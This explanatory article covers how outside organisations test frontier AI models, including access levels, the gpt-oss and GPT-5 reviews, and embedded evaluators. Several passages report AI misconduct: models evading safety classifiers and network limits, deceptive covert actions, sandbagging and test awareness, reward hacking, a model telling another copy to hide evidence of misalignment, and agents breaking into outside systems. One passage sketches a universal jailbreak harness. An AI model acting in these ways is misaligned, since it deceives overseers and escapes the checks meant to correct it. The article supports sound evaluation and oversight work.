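# Independent external testing of frontier AI models and how it compares with developers' own evaluations

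## What external testing is and how it differs from a developer's own evaluations

External testing of a frontier AI model means that an organisation outside the company that trained the model tests it, or examines the company's evidence about it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few developers build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They test each model themselves before releasing it, which is called internal evaluation. An external tester may repeat some of these tests, run new ones, or check the developer's reasoning for flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or supply additional evidence for them. How much an external result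 adds to the developer's own findings depends a good deal on what each of them could know.

### What a developer tests, and who decides on release

Researchers usually evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, is a good example of this in practice. It is more than 190 pages long, and much of the first half covers four areas of danger.

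On biology and chemistry, Anthropic assesses whether the model could help someone make a weapon. On cybersecurity, it tests whether the model can find and exploit software flaws. Opus 5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but was well behind Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, at turning a flaw into a working attack. On AI research, the concern is that a model could do the work of Anthropic's scientists and engineers and so speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 is not close to that. Anthropic also looks for misaligned behaviour, which is conduct the developer does not intend, such as misleading users or evading oversight. When it monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found occasional attempts by the model to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer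 than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic interpreted them as efforts to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of the model's own.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also writes periodic risk reports, in which it argues how much risk all its models pose together. It uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the latest risk report. Cards vary in how much they disclose about methods, and NPR says they often give little detail on how developers reached their results.

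Much of the testing measures where a model stands relative to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

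Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and protects it accordingly, though it says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. It concluded that Opus 5 does not reach CB-2. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic relied on additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in this field. Deciding whether a model reaches a threshold therefore means weighing many pieces of evidence, and an outsider who reruns one test and gets the same score has checked only one of them.

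The developer decides whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before that decision. Several developers have policies against releasing a model that tests as too risky until mitigations are in place, but they write these policies themselves and can change them. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described one such change: Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining the next level of its safety scale in the detail that its 2023 policy had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for that level. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required developers to use outside testers. The European Union's AI Act recommends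 outside testing but does not require it.

### Which model, and in what state

A developer saves many versions of a model during training. Each is called a snapshot or checkpoint, and the one the developer intends to release is the release candidate. Outsiders who tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, according to OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the version the public gets.

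Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitors and access limits that restrict what users can obtain from a model. Opus 5's safeguards let users search source code for vulnerabilities but block them from searching compiled programs, because that search is more useful to attackers.

A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer every request, which lets testers measure capability without refusals interfering. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused the tasks, which leaves open whether it could have done them. The more informative result came from the helpful-only version, which remained well below the capability that such a campaign needs.

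Elicitation means getting the strongest performance a model can give on a task. A model that fails a plainly worded chemistry question may succeed if the tester rewords the question, gives the model a search tool, or fine-tunes it (trains it further) on similar questions. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government testers' account of their first year, lists such methods and states that the institute was far from claiming to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated user could. A tester who tunes prompts on the same tasks used for scoring will overestimate the model, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and for scoring.

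A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model carries out a task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Without a harness, the model can only describe what it would do, but a harness might give it a command line, return any error messages and let it try again.

Nearly all of these terms appear in the list of what OpenAI supplied in June 2026 for an outside evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester, METR (2026), received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without safeguards), and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer.

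### What an outsider adds and what the developer keeps

The most obvious thing external testers contribute is expertise. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI told the US standards agency that no single organisation can easily hire world-class experts in every subject that bears on AI safety. Its example was a trial of whether GPT-4 helped people create biological threats, for which outside biosecurity specialists worked on the design of the tasks. Half the participants had only the internet and other existing sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. The trial found at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. Governments can also contribute highly sensitive information about threat actors, which companies mostly can't. The AI Security Institute notes that this information is often needed to work out how a capability could lead to real harm.

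Outsiders also bring their own methods. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a critical 2024 blog post from AI Lab Watch, estimates that a good suite of tests takes around 10,000 hours of work to build. It contrasts this with external red-teaming, in which a few subject experts each spend something like ten hours on open-ended attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. The two are easy to confuse in a system card, and a developer that reports external red-teaming has not necessarily let outsiders run such a suite.

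External testers also have no stake in a model's launch. The AI Security Institute argues that this lends legitimacy to its findings and to its choice of which risks to examine. The choice of risks may well matter more, because a developer's tests can only reveal problems the developer thought to test for. However, the institute considered the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

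Developers, however, have evidence that outside testers usually lack. Anthropic evaluates many snapshots during training and bases its final determination on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also reviews its training data and monitors how the model behaves when staff use it. Outsiders see such evidence only when the developer gives them access. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic provided nonpublic evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this material cannot simply go into a system card because part of it could help malicious actors and part, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

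Time may be the clearest difference. The developer has access to a model throughout its training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release in September 2026, NPR reported, although the two had agreed on five. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

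Developers may also be better at getting their own models to perform. A commenter under the AI Lab Watch post reported that an employee of one of the companies had said external evaluators are very slow and the company is far better at elicitation. This is self-serving hearsay, but it is not implausible, because developers have the training data and more time.

These handicaps weaken negative results more than positive ones. A tester who elicits a dangerous capability in four days with an ordinary version of the model has shown that the capability exists, but a tester who finds nothing may just have had too little time. AI Lab Watch made a related argument for giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users will have, because their failure to elicit a capability is then stronger evidence that users will fail too.

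Anthropic states in the card that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Outside contributions include the AI Security Institute's tests of cyber capabilities and alignment, further external testing of the cyber safeguards, and red-teaming against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

### The main testers

A reader of system cards will keep meeting the same names.

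- METR is a nonprofit, formerly called ARC Evals, that studies what models can do autonomously and reviews developers' risk assessments; in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.
- Apollo Research looks for signs that a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions.
- Irregular, a security company once called Pattern Labs, tests models on offensive cyber tasks.
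- SecureBio covers biology.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies how models behave and is examining OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks general capability with benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for the government in areas that include chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomy and the strength of safeguards.
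- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

### From GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

In the first half of 2023 METR, still under its old name, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the evaluators as writing at the time that a reliable judgement of GPT-4's risky capabilities would need experiments on the final version of the model and fine-tuning by the evaluators. METR later described this early work as informal pilots and said that it had no formal arrangement with any developer.

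Many people had assumed otherwise, and the AI Lab Watch post was written to correct them. According to the post, METR had received no special access since those two tests. In the only recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release, Google DeepMind shared one with the British institute, but with its safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune it. The notable American developers had all promised the White House external red-teaming, but the post argued that this was no substitute.

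Governments filled some of the gap during 2024. The British institute, which had begun building its team in November 2023, reported several pre-deployment tests and a memorandum of understanding with its US counterpart on joint testing. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It later chose a private company, Scale AI, as its first independent evaluator. Under this scheme, according to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could volunteer for testing and decide whether the government saw the results.

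By mid-2026, external testing was common enough that developers were being graded on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly for its varied engagement with external testers. METR had also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* called this the first systematic study of its kind.

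In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing a final checkpoint, which was until recently the common kind of external test, could not have caught the incident because it arose too early in development.

Embedded evaluators are external testers who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to take in such evaluators, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would give similar access. At the end of September, six technology companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. By mid-October, six METR employees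 had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September.

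## Deciding what claim to test and what kind of assessment fits it

A test result supports only the claim the tester designed the test to examine. If a tester gives two models the same simple tools and one of them solves more problems, the tester has learned which model does better with those tools. The tester still does not know how much either model could do with better tools, or whether the models' safeguards would stop an attacker. A tester therefore needs to write down the claim before choosing the tests, and a reader of a system card needs to find that claim before looking at the score.

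### Three kinds of claim, and one that remains unsettled

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts most claims that outsiders test into three kinds, each needing different evidence: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models.

A capability claim is about the best performance anyone could credibly get from the model. To support it, the tester has to use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, report them along with the cost and time, and explain why this setup is a fair proxy for the claimed capability. The choice of harness alone can determine whether a capability appears. If the model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

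A safeguard claim concerns resistance to a particular kind of attacker, so the tester has to state who that attacker is, which safeguards were on, and how much effort went into the attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many prompts. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn, even after the safeguards blocked a request. OpenAI notes that weaker methods could have supported only a narrower claim, about resistance to simpler prompting. It also warns that a tester with an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look worse than it is.

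To compare models, the tester keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one harness or a small set chosen in advance. METR's time horizon is one such measurement. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup to keep their scores comparable. But a shared harness may lack a feature that one of the models needs, so a fair comparison can understate what that model can do.

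OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test claims about misaligned tendencies. It calls for more work on how the harness affects such tests, partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer may change which unintended behaviours appear. A more basic difficulty is that one genuine success proves a capability, but establishing a tendency requires knowing how often a model does something under the conditions of real use. A tester who pushes a model until it deceives someone has shown that it can deceive, but has learned much less about whether it would do so unprompted.

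Gray Swan, a testing startup, has compared how often models engage in reward hacking, or scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the rate across 25 scenarios at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is good evidence about how the two models compare on those scenarios, but it doesn't show how often either would cheat on a company's own work.

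One way to test a claim about a model's tendencies is to split it into parts that different evidence can settle. Apollo Research is doing this at OpenAI to assess whether a model might covertly work against its developer. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the claims about training and internal use, Apollo needs records that OpenAI holds.

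The claim may also have to be narrowed once the tester and developer agree on the work. In October 2026, METR proposed a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI then acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment of OpenAI's systems would be less expansive. METR's findings will therefore support only a claim about that narrower scope.

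### What each form of assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report gives three purposes for outside assessment. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, robustness means testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplementation means providing expertise or capacity the developer lacks.

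| Form | What the outsider does | Where it fits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication (confirmation) | Reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring | Results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold | Faults in the design of the tests |
| Methodology review (confirmation) | Examines whether the tests measure what the developer claims | Early on, while the developer can still change the tests | Errors in how the developer ran the tests |
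| Holistic review (confirmation) | Follows the argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion | The end of a risk assessment | Safeguards that work on paper and fail in use |
| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Applies methods of the outsider's own choosing | A representative model shortly before or after release | Capabilities that those methods fail to draw out |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would | Claims about safeguards | Attacks that only a larger and more varied crowd will find |
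| Supplementation | Designs specialised tests for the developer's internal use | Fields in which the developer lacks experts | Errors in the developer's conclusions, which the outsider has no brief to check |

METR's assessments of Anthropic's risk reports are holistic reviews. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, but a model near or past one may also need robustness testing.

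Supplementation, in which an outside organisation contributes to a developer's own evaluation, is easy to mistake for an outside check. For example, Gryphon Scientific helped design the biological risk questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its experience with dangerous biological agents presumably improved the questions, but helping to write a developer's test is different from checking what the developer concludes from it. When a system card names an outside organisation, the reader has to find out whether it helped write the test or checked the conclusions.

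OpenAI divides external assessment of its models into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. Independent evaluation is much the same as the Forum's open-ended assessment. It suits questions for which outsiders have good methods that they can run with the access a developer will grant. For GPT-5, the topics included autonomy on long tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cyber operations. Methodology review suits experiments that outsiders lack the infrastructure to run, or fields where no external test exists yet.

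In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic work of their own and report their judgements in a structured survey. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave biology experts a helpful-only model, asked them to try complete scenarios they had devised, and had them score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This can show whether the model gives usable step-by-step help or only summaries, which a fixed list of questions may miss. However, the novice scores are the experts' estimates of what a novice could do with that help.

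*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader assessment than any of these, in which auditors use non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. A tester could use such levels to state how much confidence an assessment aims to provide.

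### How outsiders reviewed the gpt-oss experiments

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and further train it. OpenAI cannot add safeguards or revoke access afterwards. It therefore needed to know whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

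To find out, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI acted as the attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an adversary with technical skill, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make versions that no longer refused and versions that specialised in biology or hacking. These mostly scored below o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology version beat o3 by a single point on one of the four internal biology tests. No model succeeded unaided in the simulated networks used to test complete cyber operations.

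OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it because few organisations besides the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. This reason seems sound, since an outsider who fine-tuned the model with far less computing power and found nothing would have shown little about what an attacker with a seven-figure budget could do.

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR (2025) says OpenAI initially gave them an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rather than gpt-oss. The reviewers also had a one-hour session with the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations for better elicitation or additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic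 risk and could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in all. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, built a new protocol test from procedures that are not available online, updated an old virology test, and separated refusals from genuine failures. It also gave reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

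- It did not give the model multiple attempts and keep the best one on every test, because it expected little further gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, among its threshold criteria, because it believed that dropping the test would leave a major gap.
- It did not combine the results of open and closed models to see how far open ones could fill in for refusals, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks anyway.

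METR made seventeen of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR counted eight. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI listed as done and METR considered only partly addressed. The criteria mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so a model's score on the fourth, ProtocolQA, could decide its classification. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR's account originally compared the draft with the published paper on this point, but OpenAI considers drafts confidential and had the comparison removed. METR says its conclusions did not change.

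In its review, METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model or whether the justifications for OpenAI's thresholds were valid. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability because their training sets were small, their harnesses were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The reviewers could suggest stronger methods but could not establish that a cleverer attacker would fail.

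SecureBio ran its own tests on versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned. On average, these versions scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's biology results were due only to its choice of tests. But the tests add no confidence that the fine-tuning found the worst case, because SecureBio tested the models it produced.

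### Splitting up the claim "this model cannot automate AI research"

Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 5 is not close to doing the work of its scientists and engineers is a claim of this type. Nobody can test the sentence "this model cannot automate AI research" as it stands, because it doesn't specify which research, how reliably, at what cost or with how much human help. A tester might take it to mean that the model, even with the best harness and budget a developer could reasonably provide, cannot on its own complete projects that take a skilled researcher several weeks. That version of the claim has at least five parts.

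1. *The model fails at such projects when it is well equipped.* This is a capability claim, and it calls for an independent evaluation with new projects written by the tester. A few convincing successes would refute it. Failures support it only as far as the tester's elicitation went.
2. *The developer's own scores are accurate.* Replication fits here, above all for results near the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum gives the very case of a developer whose model falls narrowly short on autonomous AI research. Outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests, though. In one that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, the model had to reproduce code changes from the company's internal repositories.
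3. *The developer's tests measure research.* This calls for a methodology review. The other tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss had models fix reported software problems and replicate published papers. In every case, someone else had already chosen the problem. A reviewer could reasonably object that deciding which experiment is worth running is a large part of research.
4. *Real projects still need human researchers for their essential steps.* Expert probing can examine this. Working researchers would try the model on their own unfinished projects and record where they had to take over.
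5. *The model is not hiding what it can do.* Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would undermine the evidence for the other parts. An independent evaluator with access to the model's chain of thought could look for signs of it, but this is a claim about a tendency, for which the methods are less settled.

In a holistic review, reviewers would then check whether the parts together support the original claim. The Frontier Model Forum lists reasoning errors for reviewers to watch for, including treating a lack of evidence as evidence that a danger is absent. A developer could easily make that error here, because even if all five parts were true, the model might still greatly speed up human researchers. Testing that would require comparing researchers working with and without the model.

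### Repeating the developer's tests or using the tester's own

The worked example uses both replication and tests of the tester's own design. A tester with little time often has to favour one.

The advantage of replication is that the outside tester's results can be compared directly with the developer's. If the model, prompts and scoring are the same and the scores differ by more than chance, something went wrong in one of the two runs. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication often exposes coding mistakes, biased scoring or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. But it requires a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. Agreement between the runs also doesn't show that the test measures what it is meant to measure. If a test of weapon-making ability really measures knowledge of textbook microbiology, the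 outside tester will get the same misleading score as the developer.

An external tester whose methods differ from the developer's is less likely to share its errors and blind spots. If the two reach similar conclusions, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had used the same methods. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the tasks, harness and scoring may all differ, and outside methods vary in quality. A tester can still compare models using tests it designed itself, as when METR runs one task suite on models from several companies, which gives a common scale that no single developer's reported scores provide.

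Outside testers usually add more by using their own methods than by rerunning the developer's tests, because the developer already has those results. The main exception is a test that a threshold decision depends on, which an outsider should rerun if possible. For gpt-oss, that test was ProtocolQA. METR recommended extra checks on it and reports that an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models itself, so the figures in its model card still come from the developer.

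## Agreeing on access, information, time and containment

External testers can do only what the developer's access allows, whether they rerun the developer's tests or bring their own. Before release, the model is usually on the developer's servers, and nobody else can use it without permission. A tester therefore has to negotiate which versions it can query, how much of their internals it can inspect, what information the developer will share and how much time it will have. The two must also agree on how to prevent a model without safeguards from doing damage during the tests.

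### What each kind of access makes possible

Testers need at least query access, which means they can send prompts to the model and read its replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues call this black-box access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Testers who have to wait for the public release get a poor version of this access, because safeguards can hide what the model is capable of and rate limits can prevent enough runs for a statistically meaningful result.

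Seeing a model's chain of thought helps a tester judge whether the model can't do a task or is refusing or holding back. Apollo Research had limited access to GPT-5's reasoning when it tested the model for deception in 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5 took covert actions in about 4% of Apollo's test runs, with deceptive reasoning before the action. Apollo would have found it much harder to tell deception from a mistake using the outputs alone. But models don't always put all their reasoning into words, as Anthropic (2026) cautions, so innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than incriminating reasoning.

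A helpful-only model is useful for measuring capability but is a poor guide to how the released model will behave. In Apollo's tests, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 acted deceptively in 28% of runs, seven times the rate of the ordinary version.

Testers also need to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, so that they can measure both how hard the filters are to get past and what an attacker who got past them could do. It also helps to know which layer of protection stopped an attack, which testers can't tell from a blocked reply alone. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards and found a general technique that got past some layers but not all. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, with details of the design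 and known weaknesses.

Fine-tuning on data the tester chooses can bring out skills the model has learned not to show, so a failure after fine-tuning is better evidence that the model lacks a skill than a failure after prompting. Testing with fine-tuning matters most when users will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

Developers can also share log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, or piece of text, in its answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester who samples 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer by adding up the values for its tokens. But outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which makes developers wary of sharing them.

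The deepest access is to the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the input or the model would change the output). Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing without such access to doing biology without a microscope. Testers with this access can look for the model's internal representation of a concept, alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

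Researchers have used these methods successfully on open models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried them on a closed one. The methods are also far from reliable at detecting lies. Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos 5 to find out whether the model believed its own stated reasoning, and found only weak evidence that it sometimes did not.

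### The proposed Access Levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code recognises three standards for appropriate access. "Best practice" is what model providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. "The state of the art" goes beyond this to the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "more innovative" methods go further still. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level (AL) for each standard.

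| Level and matching standard | What the tester gets | When it might suit | What the tester could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off; the system prompt; outlines of the training data and internal results; details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model | An obvious danger is present, or basic methods did not find one |
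| AL2, state of the art | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability | A danger did not appear even after further training and targeted attacks |
| AL3, more innovative | AL2 plus activations, gradients and the filters themselves; full internal reports and transcripts; a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | How near the tests came to the model's limits, and whether the developer's published results match its records |

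No level allows a tester to conclude that a model is safe. Higher levels mainly make a negative result more convincing.

The match with the Code is the researchers' own reading, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that using best-practice or state-of-the-art techniques isn't necessarily enough to comply with it. Another weakness is that a standard based on what providers accept can stay low if they all give outsiders little. Their account of time is a bit inconsistent, because they describe AL1 evaluators as having too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet give AL1 and AL2 the same minimum of 20 business days.

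They think frontier companies could clearly provide AL2 today. Developers have already provided fine-tuning, log-probabilities and some control over sampling, though not necessarily together.

A developer can also offer a high level of one kind of access and a low level of another, so a single label for overall access may hide a serious gap. Some kinds can partly make up for others. For example, log-probabilities let a tester who has only a few days get precise results from fewer runs. But even a tester with the entire training dataset would struggle to find a backdoor through queries alone, and a tester with four days will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports.

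### Why METR questioned OpenAI about GPT-5

A model may score low because it lacks the ability, because the tester used a much worse harness than one the developer knows of, or because the model has learned to hide what it can do. The tester often can't tell which without information from the developer.

METR faced this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to replicate itself outside human control. METR could not support these conclusions with its tests alone, so it also asked OpenAI for written assurances on three assumptions. OpenAI's system card summarises examples of the answers.

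| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated | Why the results depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not given the model an incentive to hide information or otherwise mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Otherwise low scores could conceal real ability, and clean reasoning would mean little |
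| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or to sabotage research | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | Otherwise experience with earlier models would be a poor guide |
| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | Otherwise METR might have measured the weakness of its own harness |

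METR's search for sandbagging is the clearest example of this dependence. METR used an automated monitor to review GPT-5's reasoning in 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But if OpenAI had trained the model to keep thoughts of sandbagging out of its reasoning, the monitor would have found nothing even if the model was sandbagging. People reading the transcripts also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was being tested and changed its approach. METR had not used rigorous countermeasures, and it believed a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. It thought this would have required an unlikely leap beyond current models, and it used OpenAI's answers to check that judgement.

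METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers, though they were OpenAI's own claims, increased its confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. When METR used a similar checklist that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, it stated that it had not verified the answers and was assuming they were true. The value of an answer such as "no known evidence" also depends on how thoroughly the company searched and whom it asked. Outsiders can't judge the exact wording for GPT-5, because METR removed it from the published report. Lucas Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

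The November checklist added a question about sabotage. A model that helps run a company's tests could tamper with the evidence that outsiders later receive. OpenAI stated that it did not rely on the new model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

By June 2026, OpenAI was also telling METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of these, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But METR warned that if later models appeared to misbehave less, they might just have become better at evading the monitors. It said a traditional pre-release evaluation could not determine whether this had happened,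 because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Staff interviews let a tester follow up on written answers by asking who looked for contradictory evidence, where they looked and what they left out. Employees need permission to answer such questions, so a tester should have that permission written into the agreement. After Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests in 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate. Anthropic says it gives METR wide access to transcripts and employees, and that employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

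### Counting the working days

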